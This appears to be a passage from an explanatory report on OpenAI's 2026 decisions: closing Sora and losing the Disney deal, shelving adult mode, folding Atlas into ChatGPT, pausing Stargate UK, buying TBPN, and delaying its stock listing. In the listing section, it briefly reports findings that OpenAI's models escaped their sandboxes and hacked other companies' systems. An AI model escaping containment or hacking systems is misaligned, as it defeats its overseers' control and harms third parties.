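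Anthropic was still growing faster. Its annualised revenue rose from more than $19 billion in March, according to om.co, to about $65 billion in July, according to Mills. The two companies count some partner sales differently, but that is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's revenue more than tripled while OpenAI's grew by 60%. OpenAI's surge also seems to have faded, as Forlini reported that its revenue growth stalled in the autumn.

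### The case for the side quests

In March, Evans doubted that focusing more on coding and business software would solve OpenAI's underlying problem. He argued that nobody yet knew the right way for people to use these models, or what OpenAI's competitive advantage could be. He saw the side projects as a search for "something more durable than a commodity model". A social video app or a device could have given people a reason to stay with OpenAI even when a rival had a better model.

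The analysts who spoke to Tech Brew thought business sales were more durable than consumer sales. Ashley said that consumer AI was becoming a commodity, while coding tools give buyers measurable benefits. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner said business sales bring larger and more predictable revenue. On this view, OpenAI had been looking for a lasting business in the wrong place, and the projects' poor record partly supports that. Sora's app reached the top of Apple's App Store but failed to keep its audience, and an agent mode that OpenAI launched in 2025 reportedly lost most of its users because they didn't know what it was for.

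The benefits to businesses are harder to measure. In August OpenAI published a 69-page report on how companies use ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) noticed that a small table in it shows no statistically significant correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. AI could still be saving those companies money, or the gains could take longer to appear. But Friar told shareholders that business customers had stopped letting staff run up open-ended AI bills and were looking at what they got for the money.

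Taylor's story about Claude Code users is good news for OpenAI's sales, but it also points to a problem for its strategy. If programmers will leave Anthropic over a high bill, they can leave OpenAI for the same reason, and by July Chinese developers were offering cheaper models that anyone can download. The private equity venture and the consulting partnerships could help OpenAI keep customers, because a company that has rebuilt its billing or customer service around one lab's agents will find it harder to switch than a programmer choosing a tool.

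## The closure of Sora and the end of the Disney deal

On 24 March 2026, eight days after the Journal published Simo's "side quests" remarks, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video generator. The closure also ended a three-month-old agreement with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman and Friar publicly explained the decision soon afterwards, but figures for Sora's costs still come from outside estimates and an unnamed source.

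### What Sora was and who used it

Sora was both a model and an app. OpenAI first showed the model, which turns a written description into a short video, in February 2024. On 30 September 2025 it released a second version that could also produce matching dialogue and sound, along with an app where users could make and share clips, including ones featuring themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI hoped to start a social network with the app. The company also had a research aim. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), it thought that models trained on large amounts of video would help AI understand the physical world.

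The app passed a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT had. It also alarmed Hollywood because people could at first freely make videos of famous characters and actors. The film studios' trade association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston all objected, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. OpenAI backed down within days and later gave studios and performers more control.

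Downloads peaked in November and then fell quickly. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam* lists the figures up to January, which are estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures. The February figure is from ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*.

| Month | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 |
| October 2025 | 2.5 |
| November 2025 | 3.2 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 |
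| January 2026 | 1.2 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 |

According to Kotaku, the Journal reported that Sora peaked at a million daily users and eventually fell below 500,000. That is less than one daily user for every twenty of the app's nearly 11 million downloads by the end of February.

### What it cost to run

Two estimates of Sora's running costs are in circulation, and the higher is fifteen times the lower. The higher one comes from Forbes, which worked with Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald. According to Windows Central, Mathivanan assumed that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of total chip time, spread over four chips, and that renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour. That puts the cost of a clip at about $1.30. Forbes multiplied this by a guess at how many clips people were making and got $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*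 cautioned that the inputs were "moving targets".

The Forbes total is probably much too high. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day. If Sora never had more than a million daily users, they would have had to average more than eleven clips each per day, and many people presumably opened the app just to watch. Even so, on the day of the closure, a widely shared post, which IBTimes UK reproduced, put the cost at $10 million to $15 million a day.

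The lower estimate comes from the Journal, which reported in late March, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. That would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users, which is believable. Sora's income hardly affects the calculation, since the $2.1 million or so that ContentGrip gives for in-app purchases would cover two days of losses. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, had already called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025.

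A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of the $45 billion that OpenAI was projected to burn in 2026. Closing Sora could directly improve the company's finances very little, and the chips it freed matter more. At $2 per chip per hour, $1 million a day rents about 20,000 chips around the clock, not counting whatever OpenAI was using to train new versions of the model.

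### The Disney agreement

Disney and OpenAI announced their agreement on 11 December 2025, in the middle of the code red. It would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars for three years. The licence covered animated characters, creatures and characters in masks, but no actors' faces or voices, according to Bloomberg's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). A clip could feature Woody from *Toy Story*, for example, but not his actor's voice. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos.

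Disney (2025) said it would buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. It would also become a major customer, using OpenAI's models to build products and giving ChatGPT to its employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. OpenAI was presumably going to give Disney the warrants in return for the use of its characters. The $1 billion was the price of a stake in OpenAI, although Kotaku describes it as a payment for services.

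Disney never bought the stake. It warned investors in December that the two companies still had to sign a definitive agreement, and *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* adds that the deal needed further negotiation and board approval. More than three months later, the deal still hadn't closed. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that no money had changed hands, and a source told Axios the same.

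OpenAI could easily do without Disney's $1 billion, as it completed its $122 billion funding round a week after the closure. The new round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. If the Journal was right that Disney's purchase valued the company at $500 billion, Disney had negotiated a good price, and its shares would have been worth about 46% more than that price.

### What OpenAI decided on 24 March

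Altman told staff about the closure at a meeting that Tuesday. OpenAI would shut down the app and the Sora website and end developers' access through the API. It also dropped a plan to put video generation into ChatGPT. At the same meeting, staff learned that Altman was handing oversight of safety and security to other executives.

In its public announcement, OpenAI first said goodbye to "Sora", then changed the wording to "the Sora app", which suggested that the model might survive elsewhere. The Hollywood Reporter wrote that video was still coming to ChatGPT, while The Information reported that OpenAI had shelved the idea. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* later cited an internal memo confirming that ChatGPT would not get video because OpenAI needed the compute more urgently for its core priorities.

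OpenAI's executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026), but some of the Sora team learned of the closure only on Tuesday morning. On Monday, the company had published a blog post about Sora's safety standards, including stricter protections for videos featuring children and teenagers. Whoever approved the post probably didn't know the app was about to close.

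OpenAI kept the research team and moved it to world models, which learn to simulate physical environments. A robot could use one to predict what will happen if it pushes a cup, or to practise a task in simulation first. According to the memo, the long-term goal was "automating the physical economy". The Decoder doubted that the research would do as well without a product, because OpenAI's best research has tended to accompany successful products. Peebles has since left to co-found a video startup.

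OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the closing date for the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company did not explain the five-month gap, but developers who had built products on Sora would have needed time to replace it. Users could export their videos before OpenAI deleted them, and could spend leftover credits on Codex.

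### How Disney found out

Reuters reported that teams from OpenAI and Disney were working on a Sora project on the evening of Monday 23 March. Half an hour after their meeting ended, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora altogether. A person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull".

Disney found out about the closure less than an hour before the public did, according to *Why OpenAI really shut down Sora* (2026), a summary of the Journal's investigation. But Altman said in an interview released on 2 April that he had given advance notice to Bob Iger, Disney's former chief executive, and to his successor, Josh D'Amaro. He recalled that D'Amaro's first words to him were "I get it".

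These accounts may describe different people at Disney. Altman could have spoken to the two chief executives while their staff carried on working. But that wouldn't explain why Reuters reported that Disney's team was told on Monday evening, while the Journal reported that Disney was told shortly before Tuesday's announcement. Altman doesn't seem to have said how much notice he gave. Either way, Disney's staff were still working on Sora the night before OpenAI announced its closure.

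### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI has consistently cited compute as the reason for closing Sora. Its spokesperson Kayla Wood pointed to growing demand for compute in a statement to The Verge (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). Altman said, "It's always about compute." Friar told CNBC, "We just are facing a lack of compute," and said that OpenAI often holds back models and features for the same reason.

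Altman said the shortage had become more pressing since the Disney deal because the next generation of models and the agents built on them would be more important than he had expected three or six months earlier. He compared the decision to close Sora to the period around GPT-3, an early language model, when OpenAI closed several projects that were going well to concentrate on it. One of those was in robotics, where the Sora researchers are now supposed to help.

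The company has an interest in this explanation, since a shortage of chips is less embarrassing than a lack of users. The Decoder thought the lack of users was probably decisive, because OpenAI would not have closed a fast-growing app. Altman had said at launch that the company would discontinue the app if it didn't satisfy people. But the app's unpopularity doesn't explain why OpenAI also withdrew the API or kept video out of ChatGPT, which already had an enormous audience.

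Competition is a better explanation for those decisions. Chinese companies were selling better video models at lower prices, according to The Decoder, and Google's Veo models had improved greatly. Industry sources also told The Verge that Sora was behind its rivals. Catching up would have meant using even more compute on a product that brought in almost no revenue.

Sora had copyright problems, but there is little sign that they caused its closure. Axios pointed out that closing Sora removed "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before a listing, though nobody at OpenAI has given this as a reason. The company had just partly addressed the copyright problem by licensing characters from Disney. It also kept image generation in ChatGPT, which raises many of the same questions about copyright and fake pictures of real people but needs far less computing.

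The link between Sora's closure and the listing comes mainly from newspapers. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) quotes the Journal's description of the closure as part of a refocusing on business and coding "ahead of a potential initial public offering". That phrase gives the timing and suggests a motive, but the Journal does not attribute the motive to anyone at the company. Reuters likewise mentions the coming listing as background. Axios went further, writing in its own analysis that power-hungry, unprofitable products were bound to go first before an IPO. The listing could still have mattered indirectly, by making growth in coding and business sales more urgent.

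OpenAI's decision not to add video to ChatGPT is the best evidence for the compute explanation. If the company had mainly wanted to strengthen ChatGPT, adding video would have been an obvious step, especially with Google improving its own video models. But if 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had made one ten-second clip a week, at the $1.30 that Mathivanan estimated, it would have cost about $1.7 million a day, more than the whole Sora app was losing. OpenAI could have reduced the cost by offering video only to subscribers, but it evidently thought that even the chips needed for that would be more useful elsewhere.

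Altman gave a second reason for keeping Sora out of ChatGPT. MediaPost's *OpenAI, Disney* quotes him as saying that succeeding with a product in which people could "watch a lot of videos" would have created incentives that OpenAI didn't want. He more likely meant the incentive to keep people scrolling, which is how video feeds usually make money, though MediaPost took him to mean that demand would have grown too fast. But OpenAI had accepted that incentive when it launched the app six months earlier, and Altman said that the company was still discussing video in ChatGPT until "the compute crunch came".

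### After the closure

Disney and OpenAI kept discussing other ways to work together, and Altman said in April that he hoped to find one. TheWrap reported that Disney's plans to use OpenAI's models and give its staff ChatGPT were under review at that point. On 5 August, Disney announced an agreement with TikTok instead. The agreement lets TikTok creators use material from hundreds of films and other titles from Pixar, Marvel, Star Wars and other brands, according to *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨* (毕, 2026).

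Sora may return under another owner. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating with the startup that Peebles had founded with Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The startup would adapt Sora and sell it to film-makers as a professional tool, and OpenAI would receive shares in return, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, which labs normally guard closely. Neither company had commented.

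Such a deal would suit a company that was short of chips but still thought its video model had value. The startup would presumably have to find its own computing capacity, and OpenAI would share in any profit. Friar had not ruled out such an arrangement in March, when she said of creative tools, "It's not a 'never.'"

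## Other projects that were paused, merged or kept

OpenAI cut back some of its other secondary projects and continued others. It shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT, stopped handling purchases, paused a data centre in Britain and folded its Atlas browser into a new desktop app. It kept working on robots, consumer devices and health, and it bought a talk show.

Rumage (2026) published the fullest journalist's list of OpenAI's side projects, *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'*, on 13 April, a month after Simo's speech. It listed seven projects as active and only two, Sora and adult mode, as closed.

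### Adult mode

Adult mode would have let adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced it on X in October 2025, citing the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and planned to release it that December. Two months before the announcement, he had said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", according to Fortune (2025).

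Altman announced the erotic mode without warning his staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that people were reportedly spending less time on ChatGPT when he made the announcement.

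Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI had introduced an advisory board on wellbeing and AI. When the company briefed its members on adult mode in January 2026, they unanimously opposed it. They thought some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would get around the protections. One adviser, thinking of people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the board it intended to go ahead.

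The company planned to keep minors out by using AI to estimate each user's age. The Decoder reports that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million users each week were under 18, so at that rate about 12 million of them would have gained access. OpenAI said its error rate was normal for the industry and that it was still improving the system, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

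OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material. When engineers added such material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. This account comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which is based on Financial Times reporting.

OpenAI announced two decisions about adult mode in March. Early in the month it postponed the launch, which had already slipped from December to the first quarter. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, including ChatGPT's intelligence, personality and personalisation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. The company acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems, but said adult mode was still coming.

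On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its plan to allow sexual chats. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of these chats and of emotional attachment to AI, because there wasn't enough evidence. It also said it was dropping side projects to concentrate on productivity tools such as coding assistants.

OpenAI's focus changed in those three weeks. In early March, adult mode lost out to improvements for ordinary ChatGPT users, much like those in the code red memo. By the end of the month, it lost out to tools for work. The project had probably become hard to justify regardless of the company's focus.

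The project would mainly have used the time of engineers and safety staff. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the decision well, because OpenAI planned to launch with text only. The project could also have damaged the company's reputation. Some investors asked why OpenAI would take that risk for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. The investors had just seen the rival lab xAI get into trouble when its Grok model made fake nude images of real people, including children.

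Gus Hurwitz, a law and technology scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would see the retreat first as "a pure business decision", since a company in OpenAI's position wouldn't want to frighten potential investors with legal or political uncertainty. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. These explanations overlap because harm to users had also become a financial risk. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

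Safety problems probably explain more of the decision on adult mode than focus does. OpenAI was prepared to overrule its advisers, so their vote alone didn't stop the project. An age check that let in millions of teenagers was harder to ignore, and fixing it would have taken staff OpenAI wanted for other work. Focus helps explain why the company stopped setting new launch dates in March. But adult mode was already late when Simo gave her speech, and with a reliable age check it might have been a cheap way to attract subscribers.

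OpenAI still had no launch date for ChatGPT's adult content option in September, and the chatbot's restrictions on erotic content remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Shopping and the Atlas browser

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, letting people buy from Walmart, Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants without leaving ChatGPT. It discontinued the feature six months later. Rumage writes that handling retailers' transactions had proved harder than expected. The company said it would concentrate on helping people find products.

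ChatGPT users can still describe a product or upload a picture of one, then compare prices and descriptions side by side. Retailers that want to sell inside ChatGPT can build their own app for it and process the payments themselves. OpenAI gave up handling purchases itself but kept product search, which is also a natural place to put advertising.

The Atlas browser lasted a little longer. OpenAI released it for Mac in October 2025 to both free users and subscribers. A sidebar let people ask ChatGPT about the page they were reading, and Atlas could remember what they had looked at. In a preview for some paying users, an agent could carry out tasks on websites.

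Under the superapp plan, OpenAI would broaden the Codex app first and then merge ChatGPT and Atlas into it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026). On 9 July, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. The new ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files. A second browser runs on OpenAI's servers, where agents can work remotely, according to Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026).

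OpenAI presented this as building on what it had learned. OpenAI's James Sun thanked Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". In *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, Bonifacic (2026) likewise argued that the company had changed its browser strategy without giving up on browsers.

That is fair as far as the agents go, but OpenAI did give up a browser that people could have used for all their browsing, in place of Google's Chrome. OpenAI's closure notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, explains how to move bookmarks to Chrome and recommends a ChatGPT extension for it. It also mentions that browsers need constant security maintenance. OpenAI can avoid some of that work by running its assistant inside a browser that Google maintains, but it then depends on a competitor's product.

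### Stargate UK

Stargate is OpenAI's plan to build data centres around the world. OpenAI, Nvidia and the data centre company Nscale announced the British part in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. They planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and possibly increase that to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data center project, on 9 April 2026. It said it was still exploring the project and would go ahead once regulation and energy costs made a long-term investment possible, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI didn't mention focus or side quests in its statement. The regulatory problem was copyright, since AI companies want to train models on published work without negotiating with every owner.

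Energy costs are a believable reason, but probably not a sufficient one. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 8,000 chips would use about 105 million kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity cost 10 pence more per kilowatt-hour than in another country, the annual bill would be about £10.5 million (roughly $14 million) higher. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million a year. An extra cost equal to a tenth of the rent could make another country more attractive, but OpenAI must have known British electricity was expensive when it announced the project seven months earlier.

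Bloomberg linked the pause to the listing, writing that OpenAI was reining in its spending plans before going public. The company's statement neither supports nor contradicts this interpretation. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* also suggested that wider uncertainties lay behind the stated reasons.

OpenAI and its partners had made little progress on Stargate UK by the first quarter of 2026, when work should have been well under way, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*. The £31 billion in that headline refers to a wider package of technology investment in Britain. The project was still on hold in July, when the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

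Other companies have since had similar trouble with data centres in Britain. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported in September that another project was having difficulty getting enough power, and Microsoft has pulled out of a delayed Nscale data centre in Essex, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Power shortages, like power prices, make data centres harder to build in Britain.

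OpenAI paused Stargate UK two weeks after closing Sora because it lacked compute. The pause did not worsen the immediate shortage, because the data centre's 8,000 chips were not yet running. They would also have been less than half of the roughly 20,000 chips that Sora's reported losses could have rented. OpenAI was staying in Britain and still planned to expand its London office, Quartz reported.

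### Health, jobs, robots and devices

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, about a month after Altman postponed work on health agents in his code red memo. The product lets people connect medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, which ChatGPT can then use when answering questions. OpenAI relies on a partner, b.well, for access to the records, and bought Torch Health for technology that helps put the data in context. Rumage listed the product as active in April.

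The jobs platform was still only a plan at that point. OpenAI had announced in September 2025 that the platform would match employers with workers who know how to use AI, and expected to launch it by mid-2026. The company also planned to offer certificates in AI skills. Neither project fits easily with an instruction to focus on coding and business customers, although employers might have paid for the jobs platform.

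OpenAI expanded its work on robotics. It had taught a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube before closing its robotics division, and it started hiring for robotics again in January 2025. About a year later it had 100 people collecting data to teach a robotic arm household tasks, such as folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster, according to Business Insider reporting cited by Rumage. In March 2026 OpenAI moved Sora's researchers onto work that could help robots. The Next Web reports that robotics and software agents were the two areas that would receive resources freed by the cuts.

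Altman is developing the devices with Jony Ive, whose hardware company OpenAI bought in 2025. The Information reported that 200 engineers were working on a smart speaker, glasses and a lamp. OpenAI had announced no products by April, but Altman had already denied that the project would close.

OpenAI's science group doesn't appear in Rumage's inventory. On the day the company closed Sora, it published an updated Model Spec, the document that governs how ChatGPT behaves. Axios noted that OpenAI framed its mission in the document around access to AI in health, science, education and work, and included nothing like consumer entertainment. This suggests OpenAI's leaders still valued scientific work, but it doesn't show whether the science group kept its staff or compute.

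### The purchase of TBPN

On 2 April 2026, about three weeks after Simo's speech, OpenAI announced that it was buying the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live technology talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays started in October 2024. They broadcast for three hours every weekday to a small audience that is influential in Silicon Valley. Some people thought the announcement was a late April Fools' joke, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026).

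Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reports that Simo announced the purchase herself and acknowledged that it was unusual. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but the Financial Times put it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Media Expansion*. At that price, OpenAI may have spent almost as much on the show as Sora was reportedly losing in a year.

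TBPN is winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, so OpenAI evidently didn't buy the show for its revenue. Simo wanted the team's talent for communications and marketing, and said it would help OpenAI explain to people how AI affects their lives. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) describes the purchase as an effort to shape the public conversation about AI. That would clearly be useful to a company preparing to sell shares, although OpenAI didn't mention the listing among its stated reasons.

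TBPN is supposed to keep its editorial independence and choose its own guests. Altman called it "my favorite tech show" and said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. But OpenAI placed the show, which covers the company, in its strategy organisation. The hosts now report to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose work includes improving OpenAI's public image.

### Why some projects survived

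The table shows what happened to each project. If the last column gives a month, the entry describes the project as of that month, and its status may have changed by December.

| Project | Decision | Stated reason | State in December 2026, or when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult mode | Postponed in early March 2026, then shelved indefinitely | Higher-priority work; need for research on its effects | No launch date (September) |
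| Shopping | Instant Checkout ended around March 2026; product search kept | Focus on helping people find products | Product search active; retailers handle payments (April) |
| Atlas | Closure announced on 9 July 2026 | Moving its functions into ChatGPT and Codex | Discontinued, with a closing date of 9 August |
| ChatGPT Health | Kept | None given | Active (April) |
| Science group | No cut listed in Rumage's inventory | None given | Unconfirmed |
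| Jobs platform | Kept | None given | Planned for mid-2026 (April) |
| Robotics | Kept and given more resources | "Automating the physical economy" | Active (April) |
| Consumer devices | Kept | None given | In development, with no product announced (April) |
| Stargate UK | Paused on 9 April 2026 | Energy costs and regulation | Still paused (July) |
| TBPN | Bought in April 2026 | Helping people understand AI's effects | Owned by OpenAI (April) |

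Revenue doesn't explain which projects OpenAI kept. It kept the devices and robots, which had nothing on sale, and TBPN, which was giving up its advertising income. It dropped Instant Checkout, which served people who were making purchases, and adult mode, which Altman had expected to help sales.

Computing needs explain Sora's closure much better than they explain the other decisions. A talk show uses almost no computing power, but neither does a checkout page, and text chats use far less than video. Robotics research can need a great deal, yet OpenAI was putting more into it.

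Support from a top executive may have helped some projects survive. Altman publicly defended the device project, and both he and Simo championed TBPN. But Altman's support didn't save adult mode, which he had announced himself, bypassing his own staff.

Most of the cancelled products had run into serious problems. Sora had lost its audience, checkout was difficult to run, and adult mode couldn't reliably keep children out. The devices and robots had not yet reached customers, so they had had less opportunity to fail, and they might open up large new markets. OpenAI's leaders may have been less interested in having fewer projects than in ending the ones that were already disappointing them.

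## The stock market listing and its postponement to 2027

OpenAI made most of its product cuts in March and April 2026, when it was reportedly aiming to go public by the end of the year. It gave up that target over the summer, and the latest reports put the listing in the first half of 2027. The new date is close to the original plan. According to Fortune (2025), Reuters reported in October 2025 that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, was thinking of filing in late 2026 and listing in 2027.

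### How the date moved

| When | Whose account | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reuters, on Friar's plans | 2027 |
| January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 8 June | OpenAI | No date; "it may be a while" |
| 25 and 26 June | The New York Times, then Bloomberg | Possibly 2027 |
| August | Friar, speaking to staff | 2027, or sooner |
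| 11 September | Altman | Not 2026 |
| 4 November | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Ready in 2027 |
| 1 December | The Financial Times | First half of 2027 |

The Journal's sources said in January that OpenAI was speeding up its plans to list because of its rivalry with Anthropic. It had begun informal talks with banks and hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor as an executive overseeing investor relations, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market*. The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first* adds that executives worried Anthropic would list first. The first lab to list can sell to investors who don't yet own shares in one, and its price becomes the benchmark for valuing the next.

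Altman said on a podcast in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. But in April 2026 The Information reported that he wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter, while Friar thought the organisation wasn't ready and questioned whether slowing revenue growth could support his $600 billion plan for servers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, which summarises the report, says Friar was left out of some important discussions about infrastructure because of the disagreement. According to an article on index.vn, the Journal then reported that she feared OpenAI might not meet the reporting standards for public companies. An OpenAI spokesperson called the Journal's story clickbait.

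In public, Friar was more positive. She told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example in how it measured revenue. "I want us to be ready," she said (Fortune, 2026).

She and Altman also jointly denied any friction. Analysts at the research firm PitchBook (2026) thought the denial revealed more than OpenAI's missed revenue target. That seems unfair, since they would presumably have read silence as a bad sign too. They made a better argument about money, which was that OpenAI's infrastructure obligations were fixed while its revenue was not. They put those obligations at $1.15 trillion, though later reporting gives about $750 billion up to the end of the decade. Investors would need several more quarters of results to judge the company. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook already thought a listing in mid- to late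 2027 was more realistic than one in 2026.

On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI announced its own filing a week later, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," OpenAI wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). The company had not decided when to list and said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which it didn't name. Filing the draft S-1, the registration document for a share sale, gave it the option of listing sooner if that turned out to be best.

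The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, Bloomberg followed with its own report a day later, and CNBC reported that the company had not set a date or held any pre-listing meetings with investors. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%.

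### Price or safety

In June, OpenAI was reportedly waiting to list because of price. Advisers doubted that it could get a $1 trillion valuation in market conditions at the time, and Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price.

Altman gave a different reason on September 11, when he told Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that "given everything happening with safety", this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI felt no pressure to list and ruled out a 2026 listing. Estrada calls this the first on-the-record confirmation of the delay.

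Altman was responding to public alarm that had begun a few days earlier, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry over safety concerns. Coxon wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" within this decade. Calls to slow AI development followed. Altman told Shontell that OpenAI still had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. He said the listing would depend partly on the state of the business and partly on "what the moment is like in society with this technology" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

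OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 eleven weeks before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't explain that preference. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that Friar told staff in August, about three weeks before Altman's interview, that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. She did not make the timing conditional on safety. Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether apocalyptic fears about the future were easier to talk about than present concerns. Anthropic, the company Coxon had just left, went public two months after the resignation.

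Altman's reason could still have been sincere, because OpenAI had safety problems to explain. In August Axios cited findings that its models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other companies' systems. A prospectus published that autumn would have had to disclose these incidents as risks. Fear of AI could also have lowered the share price. OpenAI most likely postponed the listing to 2027 because of doubts about price and readiness, and the alarm in September gave Altman a good moment to confirm the delay.

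### Raising money privately

OpenAI turned to private investors instead. By mid-September they had offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Even the lower figure was above the $1 trillion that in June had looked doubtful for a listing. But private and public valuations aren't quite comparable. Private investors often negotiate protections, such as getting their money back first if someone buys the company, and agree to a higher valuation in return. OpenAI hasn't published the terms of this round.

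*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that by early November the company's fundraising was falling short. The most detailed account is a Financial Times story published on 1 December, for which the newspaper spoke to six people familiar with the fundraising. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that story at length, and *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) gives the same main figures.

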